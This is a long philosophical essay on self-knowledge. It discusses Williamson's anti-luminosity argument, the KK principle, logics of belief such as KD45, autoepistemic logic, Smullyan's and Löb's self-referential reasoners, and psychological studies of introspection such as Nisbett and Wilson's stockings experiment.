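### The cold morning

Williamson imagines someone, whom we can call Clara, who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she does nothing but concentrate on whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds, which gives over twenty million moments if dawn is at six. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as a conflict between four claims:

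1. Clara feels cold at dawn.
2. Clara does not feel cold at noon.
3. *Luminosity*: if Clara feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
4. *Margin for error*: if Clara knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

Since Clara feels cold at dawn, luminosity implies that she knows she does. The margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Luminosity implies that she knows this too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. If we repeat these two steps millions of times, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. The first two claims are part of the story, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

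Claim 3 says that Clara *knows* she feels cold, not just that she is in a position to know, because she is already doing all she can to find out. Perhaps nobody can make up her mind in a millisecond. But Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that we could avoid this problem by keeping the same number of steps and having Clara warm up more slowly.

Claim 4 resembles the premise behind the paradox of the heap, that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, but it applies only when Clara *knows* that she feels cold. Without that restriction, it would say that whenever Clara feels cold she still feels cold a millisecond later, which by itself implies that she never warms up. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, agrees that the restriction keeps the claim from being paradoxical, but adds that this alone is not a reason to believe it.

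Williamson believes this because he holds that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. Clara cannot notice a change in how she feels over a millisecond, so her confidence that she feels cold hardly drops in that time. If she feels cold now but will not a millisecond from now, she will then be almost as confident that she feels cold, and she will be wrong. Williamson concludes that her confidence now, though correct, is not reliable enough for knowledge.

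Clara still knows at dawn that she feels cold. The argument implies only that at one or more moments near the point where the feeling stops, she feels cold but can't know it. Pain can also fade gradually, and something can gradually stop looking purple, so the same argument seems to apply to nearly every state. Williamson extends it to what our words mean, what evidence we have and what it is rational for us to believe. He exempts only trivial conditions, such as existing.

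### Could she stop believing it just in time?

Srinivasan defends Williamson but accepts that safety alone does not establish the margin for error. Suppose I look out of the window and correctly believe that it is raining, but I am seeing a film of rain that a prankster is showing on a screen outside. I don't know that it is raining, because I could easily have had a false belief, since I would have believed it was raining even if the rain had just stopped. But if Clara stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about it. Berker argues that Williamson has not ruled this out.

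Srinivasan replies that Clara must avoid not only having a false belief but also coming close to having one. People who believe something in one situation tend to believe it in very similar situations. If I see a jar of 1,000 marbles and think it contains a lot, I would tend to think the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, even if Clara stopped believing just in time, she could easily have kept believing for another millisecond.

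Berker earlier considered a similar principle and objected that applying it repeatedly leads to a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that anyone's beliefs and experiences could differ so much. Srinivasan finds this less absurd, since long psychological conditioning might produce such a person. She also points out that this person would be too unlike Clara to affect what Clara knows.

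However, this defence assumes that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are separate. Weatherson imagines a Mr Davis in whom a single brain state is both the feeling and the belief, much as Shoemaker thought that a belief is part of the belief that one has it. When the feeling stops, the belief stops too, so Mr Davis could not have had that belief falsely. Berker appeals to a weaker connection, on which someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold will believe that she feels cold only if she really does. He thinks that Williamson can't simply assume that there is no such connection, since people who think that feelings are luminous typically think so because they believe there is one.

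This is a good reply to the argument from safety, but it does not show that anything is luminous. Weatherson says it is an open question whether people are like Mr Davis, and he accepts that we may have no luminous states.

### Almost believing something false

Williamson tries to allow for such a connection by focusing on degrees of confidence. Even if Clara stops believing that she feels cold as soon as she stops feeling cold, her confidence does not suddenly disappear. Just afterwards, she almost believes that she feels cold, and Williamson thinks this is enough to show that she did not know it just before.

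To show that this is too demanding, Berker imagines measuring feelings of cold in units called freezons. Clara's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to minus 50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls exactly in step. Her confidence drops below the level needed for belief just when she stops feeling cold. Berker thinks this makes her beliefs about whether she feels cold as reliable as they could be.

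Srinivasan disagrees, and gives the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is full. When it is only a fifth full, he is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, though anyone can see that it is not. So adjusting one's confidence to match the facts in this way does not make one perfectly reliable.

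Henrietta, who watches glasses drain, is a better judge. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then rises steeply. It reaches 80 per cent, the level she needs for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. All her beliefs are true, but an instant earlier she was 79 per cent confident of something false. If being confident of something involves being willing to act on it, she would sometimes have acted on that falsehood. Srinivasan thinks Henrietta therefore does not know that the glass is half empty at the moment it becomes so.

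Berker considers a light that should turn red when a room passes a certain temperature. No real light could change colour in an instant, but we would still be right to rely on a good one. He thinks that requiring a sudden change would mean requiring perfect reliability. Srinivasan answers that even Henry knows some of the time that a glass is at least half full, so her standard does not require perfection. Both seem partly right, though it is hard to be sure. The light is reliable, but someone who sees it glow faintly just as the room reaches the threshold temperature may not know that the room has reached it. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, concludes that nobody has yet given a successful version of Williamson's argument, even taking Srinivasan's defence into account.

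Srinivasan also accepts that feeling cold would be luminous for a creature whose confidence dropped suddenly at exactly the right moment. She sets such creatures aside because she is asking whether our own states are luminous, but they matter for a claim about rational agents in general. Clara's confidence fades gradually because she is human, and this doesn't seem to make her less rational. Rationality doesn't seem to rule out a sudden drop either. Smithies, whose claims concern ideally rational agents, could therefore say that Williamson has found a limit on human powers of discrimination.

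### Knowing that one feels like this

In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan grants that feeling cold is not luminous but thinks something close to it is. Clara can attend to her feeling and think "I feel *this*", instead of describing the feeling as cold. On Duncan's view, the feeling itself is then part of her thought. A millisecond later, when the feeling has changed slightly, she can no longer have that thought, so she can't have it falsely. She also can't mistake the feeling for a slightly different one this way, because she would have to have the other feeling to think "this" about it. She can still wrongly believe that she feels the same as she did a moment ago.

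The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Duncan with philosophers who use acquaintance to argue that some states, such as intense sensations, may be luminous. Duncan's argument seems to apply to faint sensations too, as long as the person attends to them.

Duncan argues that "I feel this" is less trivial than "I am here", which a kidnapped man with a sack over his head knows without having any idea where he is. Clara grasps what her feeling is like, so she can rule things out, for example that she feels hot. This is easy when she is shivering, but it requires comparing her feeling with what she means by "hot", and Duncan admits that people are not perfectly reliable at applying such words to their feelings. So what she can always know about her feeling is less than people usually want to know when they ask how someone feels.

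The reply is also of limited use for beliefs, because on the usual view they have no characteristic feel for the thought to contain.

### Luminosity with exceptions

According to Friction, Stoljar distinguishes exceptionless luminosity from generic luminosity and holds that his account needs only the generic kind. He therefore doesn't need to find a state that is immune to Williamson's argument. A generic claim, such as "dogs have four legs", can be true even though some dogs have three. Likewise, it can be true that people who feel cold are in a position to know it, even if Clara is not at one moment in the late morning. The contradiction depends on luminosity holding at every moment when she feels cold, so a single exception is enough to avoid it.

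This reply fits the introspection principle, which already applies only other things being equal. The reply would be unconvincing if it could dismiss any counterexample, but Williamson's exceptions all occur near the borderline, where people find it hard to classify anything. Stoljar already allows for a similar limit in the case of the thousand-sided figure.

Some philosophers can't easily give up exceptionless luminosity. Smithies's claim about justification allows no exceptions, and neither does the foundationalist view that all our knowledge rests on states we can't be in without being able to know that we are in them. Weatherson points out that this kind of foundationalism faces a problem even if Williamson's argument fails. We clearly know many things, but it is an open question whether we have any luminous states, so our knowledge can hardly depend on having them.

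### Knowledge and true belief

Most of this dispute is about whether Clara's belief is safe enough to be knowledge, not whether she has the belief. In Berker's example, she believes that she feels cold exactly when she does feel cold. If Williamson is right, she lacks knowledge at the end but still has a true belief.

Barnett makes a similar point about rationality. If you can believe that p without being able to know that you believe it, and rationality never requires what you can't do, then rationality does not always require you to know what you believe. But it might still require you to *believe* that you believe that p, since people can believe things they are in no position to know. This is the second of the three requirements Barnett distinguishes. Suppose you are driving through a district full of fake barns and happen to look at a real one. It might be irrational for you not to believe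 that it is a barn, although you arguably don't know that it is, because you could easily have been looking at a fake.

Williamson's argument would threaten the requirement about belief only with the added premise that rationality never requires people to believe what they can't know. Barnett considers this premise more controversial than anything the argument is usually thought to assume. The comparison with the barn is also imperfect, because you have no sign there that anything is wrong, whereas Clara may be able to tell that she is close to the borderline. It might then be reasonable for her to suspend judgement, but because her feeling was hard to classify, not because her belief would fall short of knowledge.

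### Knowing that one knows

Knowledge can also come and go gradually, so Williamson's argument should apply to it as well. The *KK principle* says that whoever knows that p knows that they know it. It parallels positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes p believes that it believes p. *Transparency and the KK Principle* (Das and Salow, 2018) defends a weaker version, that whoever knows that p is *in a position* to know that they know it. Part of its appeal is that it would be strange to say "It's raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is."

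Some philosophers reject both Williamson's argument about feeling cold and the KK principle. Murali Ramachandran's *Anti-luminosity* argues that Williamson's argument fails but that the KK principle has a counterexample.

Williamson's counterexample is Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of trees by eye. In Das and Salow's simplified version, whenever Magoo judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Looking at a tree 100 inches tall, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall, but nothing stronger. Suppose he also believes that he *knows* it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have believed the same about a tree 98 inches tall. That tree would still have been at least 95 inches tall, but he would have known only that it was at least 93. His belief that he knows could therefore easily have been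 false, so he does not know that he knows.

Das and Salow answer by asking how Magoo would find out what he knows. People sometimes find out what they know by attending to the world. For example, someone packing for a holiday goes through her friends' addresses, recalls them all, and concludes that she knows where everyone lives. Das and Salow think she is following the rule "if p, believe that you know that p". Byrne had warned that someone who follows this rule when she believes p without knowing it will reach a false conclusion. But if she does know that p, her conclusion is true.

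In this respect the rule resembles the rule for inferring "p or q" from p. Most philosophers accept that someone who knows that p can come to know that p or q by inferring it. Das and Salow think that a person can come to know that she knows in much the same way. To show this, they must explain why the 98-inch tree doesn't make Magoo's belief unsafe. Safety rules out only nearby false beliefs with the same *basis*, since it doesn't matter that I could easily have been wrong using a quite different method. Whether Magoo's belief is safe therefore depends on what the basis of an inferred belief is.

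They imagine a woman who sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had just nearly escaped. If it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have made the same inference. She obviously knows that there is a sheep or a cow. So the basis of her belief can't just be that she inferred it from something she *believed*, because she could easily have formed a false belief on that basis.

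The basis of her belief could instead be that she inferred it from something she believed *because she saw it*. This gives the right answer about the sheep, but it also supports Williamson, because Magoo would be relying on his eyes in front of the shorter tree too. Das and Salow reject it because they think a belief's basis should help to explain why the belief is true, without irrelevant detail. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin would have ended up there from almost anywhere, so its exact starting point does not help to explain why it did. Similarly, the woman would have reached the same true conclusion if she had learned about the sheep in some other way. They conclude that the basis of her belief is that she inferred it from something she *knew*.

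They then treat Magoo the same way. In front of the 100-inch tree, he starts from something he knows and infers that he knows. In front of the shorter tree, he would mistakenly infer the same thing from something he merely believed. Because that mistake would have a different basis, it does not make his actual belief unsafe.

Williamson could deny that the two cases are alike, because the presence of a sheep guarantees that there is a sheep or a cow, whereas a tree's height does not show that Magoo knows anything about it. Boyle and Barnett raised the same kind of objection to Byrne. Williamson could also deny that we can identify the basis of a belief before deciding whether the belief is knowledge. Das and Salow cite him as holding this view about which possibilities count as near, and think it natural to extend it to bases. They reply that without an independent way of identifying bases,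 nobody can show that Magoo's belief is unsafe, so the objection to KK fails too. But Williamson might find it obvious that Magoo would reason in the same way about both trees. He would find it harder to object to an explanation in terms of knowledge instead of belief, because he holds that knowledge is a mental state.

Even if this defence works, the KK principle needs restrictions. Someone might know a friend's phone number only in that his fingers can dial it, and so be unable to reason from it. Or I might remember that Germany won the 2014 World Cup, but begin to doubt my memory when I ask whether I really know it. Daniel Greco's *Could KK Be OK?* defends the principle differently, by allowing what counts as knowledge to vary with context. On this view, KK holds within any one context but can fail across contexts.

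Das and Salow admit they have shown only that the belief is safe, which may not be enough for knowledge. They also allow that people may have no reliable way to tell *whether* they know something. The man who believes the fortune-teller could reason from "I will meet a beautiful stranger" to "I know that I will", and his reasoning might seem to him just like that of someone who does know. So people who know something might always be able to find out that they know it, even if those who don't know it can't always find out that they don't.

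## What do logical models say about a reasoner that reasons about its own beliefs?

Logicians often build positive introspection, the belief version of the KK principle, into their models of rational agents. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced such models in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). These models can show exactly what follows from a principle about higher-order beliefs, but not whether any agent satisfies it.

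### Hintikka's models

Let *Bp* mean "the agent believes that p", with "¬" for "not" and "→" for "if … then". Caie's *Doxastic Logic* describes the models as sets of possible worlds with a relation between worlds, which we can draw as arrows. An arrow leads from world w to world v if v is compatible with everything the agent believes at w. *Bp* is true at w if p is true at every world that an arrow from w leads to. For example, if Anna believes that it is raining but has no view about whether the shops are open, every arrow from her world leads to a world where it is raining, and the shops are open in only some of those worlds.

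These models already idealise the agent, who believes every logical truth and everything that follows from her beliefs. Logicians usually add three principles, each of which places a condition on the arrows:

- *Consistency*: the agent never believes both p and ¬p. At least one arrow leaves every world.
- *Positive introspection*: *Bp* → *BBp*. If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, an arrow also leads from w to u (the relation is "transitive").
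- *Negative introspection*: ¬*Bp* → *B*¬*Bp*. If arrows lead from w to both v and u, an arrow also leads from v to u (the relation is "Euclidean").

To see why the second condition works, suppose that Anna believes at w that it is raining. Any world she can reach from w in two arrows can also be reached in one, so it is raining there. This means that at every world her beliefs leave open, she believes that it is raining, so at w she believes that she believes it. For the third condition, suppose that she does not believe at w that it is raining. Then an arrow leads from w to some world u where it is not raining, and every world that her beliefs at w leave open also has an arrow to u. She therefore lacks the belief at all those worlds, so at w she believes that she lacks it.

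The logic with all three principles is called KD45. It makes an agent's beliefs self-intimating and makes her infallible about them. Suppose she did not believe p but believed that she did. By negative introspection she would also believe that she did not believe p, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Such an agent could therefore never be in Kate's position of accepting a false account of her own attitudes.

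### Moorean beliefs in the models

Hintikka used his logic to explain what is wrong with Moorean sentences. Suppose that a consistent agent with positive introspection believes "p, but I don't believe that p":

1. *B*(p and ¬*Bp*), by supposition.
2. *Bp* and *B*¬*Bp*, since anyone who believes a conjunction believes both halves.
3. *BBp*, from *Bp* by positive introspection.
4. The agent now believes both *Bp* and ¬*Bp*, so she is not consistent after all.

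Without positive introspection, an agent can consistently believe that it is raining but that she does not believe it is raining. A model with three worlds shows this. Its arrows run from world 1 to world 2, from world 2 to world 3, and from world 3 to itself, and it is raining in world 2 but not in world 3. At world 2 the agent does not believe that it is raining, because the only arrow from there leads to world 3. The only arrow from world 1 leads to world 2, so at world 1 she believes both that it is raining and that she does not believe it. Her beliefs are consistent at every world because each world has an arrow leaving it. Positive introspection fails because no arrow leads from world 1 to world 3.

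Negative introspection would not rule this out. If we add arrows from world 2 to itself and from world 3 to world 2, the model satisfies negative introspection, and the agent at world 1 still has her Moorean belief.

However, the proof needs only a weaker principle than positive introspection. In *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, Páez (2020) replaces positive introspection with the principle that an agent who believes p does not believe that she doesn't believe p. This already makes line 2 of the proof impossible. David Israel proposed the same principle in the 1980s, in work that Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) summarise in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. The principle is also a formal version of Barnett's no-error requirement.

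In these models, the weaker principle is also equivalent to a ban on Moorean beliefs. An agent who believes p and also believes that she doesn't believe p will believe their conjunction, which is a Moorean belief. But she can believe p and obey the ban without having any belief about whether she believes p. For example, we can add a fourth world to the original three. It is raining in world 4, whose only arrow leads back to itself, and a new arrow leads from world 1 to world 4. The agent believes that it is raining at world 4 but not at world 2. So at world 1 she believes that it is raining, but has no belief about whether she believes it. Maria was in this position when she trusted her brother without having considered whether she did. So even if Moorean beliefs are always irrational, positive introspection does not follow.

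### Are the principles true of anyone?

Caie notes that a logic of belief such as KD45 might describe actual agents, describe idealised ones, or set out what rationality requires of an agent's beliefs. On the second reading, Caie thinks there is no real question whether KD45 is the *correct* logic, since we can study whichever idealisation is useful. The third reading differs from the second because what an ideal agent would believe is not always what a rational person ought to believe. For example, an ideal agent would presumably believe that she was ideal, but ordinary people should not believe this of themselves.

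Páez rejects positive introspection as a claim about actual agents, because someone can believe that it is raining without any "concurrent belief" about her own belief. This is clearly true if the beliefs are conscious thoughts. But a defender can reply that the higher-order belief is dispositional, like the belief that Washington is the capital, which most people hold but rarely think about.

A more serious objection is that the principle also applies to each belief it requires. If I believe that the shops are shut, I must believe that I believe it, then believe that I believe that I believe it, and so on. Barnett attributes this objection to Byrne and to the philosopher Quassim Cassam, who think that requiring self-knowledge is too demanding. The objection may be that such an endless series of beliefs is impossible, or only that no human being has one.

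Dispositional beliefs help with the first few steps but perhaps not with the rest. Most people would agree at once that there are no bicycles on the moon, on Venus or in any number of other places. But if someone asked me whether I believe that I believe that I believe that I believe the shops are shut, I would have to count the "believes" and work out what the question meant. I might well say yes, but this looks more like forming a new belief than reporting an old one.

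Barnett answers this by pointing to logic, much as he answered the worry about misleading experts. If rationality requires people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, it also requires infinitely many beliefs. "The shops are shut" entails "The shops are shut or it is raining", which entails "The shops are shut or it is raining or Anna is in Paris", and so on. Defenders of either requirement can limit it to propositions that the person considers, or say that ideal rationality is extremely demanding. Stoljar's condition that the question must matter to the person already stops the series, since hardly anyone cares about the fourth step.

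This seems a good reply to the objection that the principle demands infinitely many beliefs, but it does not show that the principle is true. Like the woman who saw the fox, someone can have no view about whether she believes the shops are shut without having accepted anything false.

### Knowing what you do not believe

Negative introspection is less plausible as a description of people. Someone who has never heard of Proxima Centauri does not believe that it has three planets, but she also has no belief about that lack of belief, and may not be able to form one. The principle is more reasonable if we limit it to questions the agent understands and has considered.

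There is still the problem of how anyone can know that she *lacks* a mental state, which Friction lists as Ernest Sosa's problem about negative introspection. If a doctor asks whether you have a headache, you can usually say "no" as readily as "yes". A headache can itself help to explain how you know you have one, but when you don't have one, there is no headache to explain how you know that. Stoljar's introspection principle does not seem to apply either, because the absence of a headache is not a conscious state. Merely not believing that you have a headache isn't enough for you to know that you don't, since you might not have paid attention.

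Stoljar discussed such knowledge in an earlier paper, *Introspective Knowledge of Negative Facts* (2012). The second-order states he appeals to in his 2026 book presumably concern everything a person is feeling at the time. If you are in such a state and a headache is not among those feelings, you can tell that you don't have one. Similarly, a shopping list without milk shows that you don't need milk only if the list is complete.

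This is plausible for a bad headache, which would be hard to leave off the list. It is less plausible for a faint ringing in the ears, which someone may notice only when asked about it. Beliefs are harder still, because most are not conscious at any given moment. To conclude that she has no opinion about a future war, a person must assume that any opinion she had would have come to mind when she considered the question. This assumption is usually reasonable, but she can take a while to recall an opinion.

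### Reasoning from what one does not believe

Computer scientists also needed an account of such assumptions, because programs often have to draw conclusions from what is missing from their information. The best-known early account is the autoepistemic logic of Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International (not the Moore of Moore's paradox). Moore and colleagues include this logic in their report.

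Moore believes that he has no elder brother because he would know about an elder brother if he had one, and he knows of none. His parents never told him so, and he did not work it out by weighing evidence. Moore contrasts this with reasoning that he is probably an eldest son because he is an MIT graduate and most MIT graduates are eldest sons. That conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. But if Moore would believe he had an elder brother if he had one, and he doesn't believe it, then he has no elder brother.

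In both cases, new information can remove a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding a premise never does. If Moore's mother tells him about a brother who grew up abroad, he will stop believing that he has no brothers. Moore's explanation is that "I believe" refers to his beliefs as a whole, so its meaning shifts when they change, somewhat as "now" refers to a different time whenever someone says it.

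Moore then asks what an ideally rational system would believe, given certain premises. Following Robert Stalnaker, he requires its set of beliefs to be "stable":

1. The set contains everything that follows logically from its members.
2. If p is in the set, so is "I believe that p".
3. If p is not in the set, "I don't believe that p" is.

The second and third conditions are positive and negative introspection, so a consistent stable system is never wrong about what it believes or does not believe. In Moore's example, the premise is "If I have an elder brother, I believe that I have one". Nothing supports the claim that he has a brother, so the claim is not in his set of beliefs. By condition 3, the set therefore contains "I don't believe that I have an elder brother". Together with the premise, this implies that he doesn't have one.

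Stability alone would allow the system to believe things for no reason, so Moore also requires every belief to follow from the premises together with the facts about what the system does and does not believe. Some premises permit more than one set of beliefs. For example, a system might start with "If I don't believe that the key is in the drawer, it is in the car" and "If I don't believe that it is in the car, it is in the drawer". It can believe either that the key is in the drawer or that it is in the car, but it has no grounds for believing both.

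Other premises permit no set of beliefs. Suppose a system's only premise is "If I don't believe that the key is in the drawer, then it is in the drawer". If the system doesn't believe that the key is there, it will notice this and conclude that the key is there. But once it believes this, the premise no longer applies, and the system has no grounds for the belief.

Moore describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory, but his definition gives no procedure for becoming one. To apply condition 3, a system must know that it will never derive p, even though it may still be drawing conclusions. If it decides too early that it doesn't believe p, it may later derive p and turn out to be wrong.

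The logic also shows how self-trust can go wrong. A stable system believes, for every p, "If I believe that p, then p". This is harmless if the system derives it as a conclusion. If the system believes p, the conditional follows from p, and if it doesn't, the conditional follows from "I don't believe that p". But a system that starts with the conditional as a premise can use it to support anything. It could believe that the key is in the drawer, observe that it believes this, and infer that the key is in the drawer. The belief would then count as grounded although it had no other support.

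### Smullyan's reasoners

Moore's system can believe that all its beliefs are true, and even that it is consistent, without contradicting itself. This is possible only because his language cannot express sentences that refer to themselves. In *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan (1987) shows what happens when a similar reasoner has to consider such a sentence.

Smullyan imagines an island on which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visiting logician believes that these are the rules, and that every inhabitant is a knight or a knave. A native says to him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Suppose the logician also believes that he is consistent and always will be. He reasons as follows:

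1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. But I always notice what I believe, so I will also believe that I *do* believe he is a knight. That would make me inconsistent.
3. I am never inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he said. So he told the truth, and he is a knight.

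The logician now believes that the native is a knight, and he notices that he believes it. So the native's statement was false, and the native is not a knight. The logician has become inconsistent because he trusted his own consistency.

The argument does not work for every reasoner. It requires that:

- The logician believes all the truths of basic logic and whatever follows from his beliefs by it, and he believes that his beliefs are closed under such reasoning.
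- Whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it.
- He believes that the previous condition is true of him.
- For some sentence k, he believes "k is true if and only if I will never believe k". (He need not believe k itself.)

Smullyan calls anyone who meets the first three conditions a reasoner of type 4. The island serves only to supply the fourth condition, which the visitor could avoid by refusing to believe the island's rules. A mathematical system often can't avoid it. Kurt Gödel showed that each of the systems he studied can prove a statement of the form "k is true if and only if k is not provable in this system". If such a system meets the other three conditions and is consistent, it can't prove that it is consistent. This is a general form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

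Smullyan calls a reasoner "peculiar" if he believes something and also believes that he doesn't believe it. The four-line proof about Moorean sentences shows that a consistent reasoner of type 4 is never peculiar. But if the visitor believes that he will never be peculiar, the native's remark makes him both peculiar and inconsistent. So a reasoner's consistency can guarantee that he avoids Moorean beliefs, even when he can't safely believe that he always will.

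### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result, which Smullyan illustrates with a visitor who has come to the island for a cure. His doctor has told him that if he believes the cure will work, it will. He trusts the doctor but has no other evidence, and he doesn't know whether he will ever believe that the cure will work. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." The visitor, who is a reasoner of type 4, thinks:

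1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. I will then believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will conclude that the cure will work.
2. If I believe that the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is just what he said, so he is a knight.
4. I now believe that he is a knight, so by step 2 the cure will work.

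By Löb's theorem, if a reasoner of type 4 has a suitable self-referential sentence and believes "If I believe that p, then p", he will believe p. Belief in one's own consistency is the special case in which p is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. For a reasoner who knows that 0 is not 1, believing "If I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to believing "I don't believe that 0 = 1". Such a reasoner, if he believes this, will come to believe that 0 = 1.

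The result is a problem for KD45, which includes consistency as an axiom. Its agents believe the axioms, so they believe that they are consistent. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that this makes the logic contradictory if its language includes the necessary self-referential sentences. Since humans can think about such sentences, Ahrenbach concludes that KD45 does not suit agents like us, and proposes two weaker logics. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, had already warned that logics like Hintikka's are no safer than their rivals once they allow self-reference.

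Part of Ahrenbach's argument seems hasty. He argues that logicians already admit self-reference when they define common knowledge, because something is common knowledge only if everyone knows both it and the fact that it is common knowledge. But Caie reports that we can add the parallel notion of common belief to KD45 and still have models in which all the axioms are true, so this kind of self-reference does not produce the contradiction. Also, a person can understand the sentence "I will never believe this sentence" without accepting any claim about when it is true. The contradiction is a more serious threat for a reasoner that knows enough arithmetic to prove such a claim about its own beliefs.

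### Knowing one's beliefs and trusting them

None of this prevents a reasoner from knowing its individual beliefs. A consistent reasoner of type 4 notices everything it believes, and it can also endorse each of those beliefs. If it believes that the shops are shut, it can infer "If I believe that the shops are shut, then they are shut", because it already accepts the second half. But it can't accept such a conditional for a claim it has not yet accepted, at least when it has the self-referential sentence that Löb's theorem requires. So it can't say in advance that whatever it comes to believe will be true.

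Negative introspection is much more limited. If a reasoner of type 4 believes, of some sentence k, that k is true if and only if it never believes k, then it can know everything it believes, but it can't know of any claim that it doesn't believe it. The reasoner knows that if it were ever inconsistent, it would believe everything, since everything follows from a contradiction. So if it believed of even one claim "I will never believe this", it could infer that it was consistent, and would then become inconsistent.

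This result is less serious than it sounds, because in Smullyan's book "believes" covers everything the reasoner will ever believe. The argument does not apply to the conclusions a system has reached so far, since they need not include everything that follows from them. A system could therefore still search its memory and report that it has not *yet* concluded that the key is in the drawer.

It is also doubtful that a rational agent should trust all its beliefs. According to Moore and colleagues, Israel thought it irrational for people to believe that none of their beliefs are mistaken. His example was an author who stands by her book but warns in the preface that it must contain errors. Smullyan points out that a system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. Relying on such a proof would be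 like trusting someone because he says that he always tells the truth. Mathematicians can prove that arithmetic is consistent, but only by using assumptions that go beyond arithmetic.

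## How well do people know their own attitudes?

The reasoners in these logical models always notice what they believe. Psychologists have tried to find out how well people do this, but their best-known experiments ask people *why* they like or chose something. Someone could be wrong about what caused her attitude and still know what she likes.

### The stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. A similar experiment with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it had mattered.

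People can also mistake an effect of their attitude for its cause. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the unfriendly version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, though these were the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features irritating.

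In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

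Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe what causes their responses, but judge what would be a plausible cause, as an outsider would. These judgements are often right. For example, if a stranger punches a man, the man knows why he dislikes the stranger, but so does anyone who was watching. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a person counts as aware of the cause of her response only if she can report it more accurately than an observer who knows the general situation.

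They admit that they picked cases in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. A shopper could then be aware of comparing the stockings without being aware of what determined the choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the shoppers wrongly claimed to know why they had chosen as they did.

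### Causes and attitudes

The stockings experiment doesn't suggest that the shoppers were wrong about *which* pair they thought best. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, and that they know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later acknowledged that the studies concern only the unconscious sources of decisions, not people's access to their current states. In 2002 he also wrote that when conscious thought produces a response, people do have privileged access to its causes, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases".

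Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review do concern attitudes themselves. In 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray played a sound to people with a fear of snakes and told them it was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeats, but they did not say that they were any less afraid. We can't tell from the experiment whether their fear had lessened without their knowing it or whether they were just as afraid but more willing to approach.

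George Goethals and Richard Reckman found a clearer error in 1973. They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue with someone the experimenters had secretly briefed to argue against them. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing all along.

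These students were wrong about a past attitude, not a present one. We would expect this error if people use the transparency method, finding out what they believe by thinking about the issue itself, because that method doesn't reveal how long they have held a belief.

Thinking about an issue can also change the attitude a person is trying to report. Gertler's Lucy, who came to doubt that she would marry Schroeder, is a fictional example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1993 study by Wilson and Dolores Kraft of people's attitudes to their dating relationships as evidence that reflecting on one's reasons can have this effect. The finding concerns the attitude itself, but it suggests that people lose track of what they thought before they reflected, not that they misreport what they think afterwards.

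Researchers find it hard to test directly whether people are right about their present states, because they often have nothing to check the reports against. For example, a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with what people said they felt. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel together examined one set of reports of experience in detail. At the end, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

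### Choice blindness

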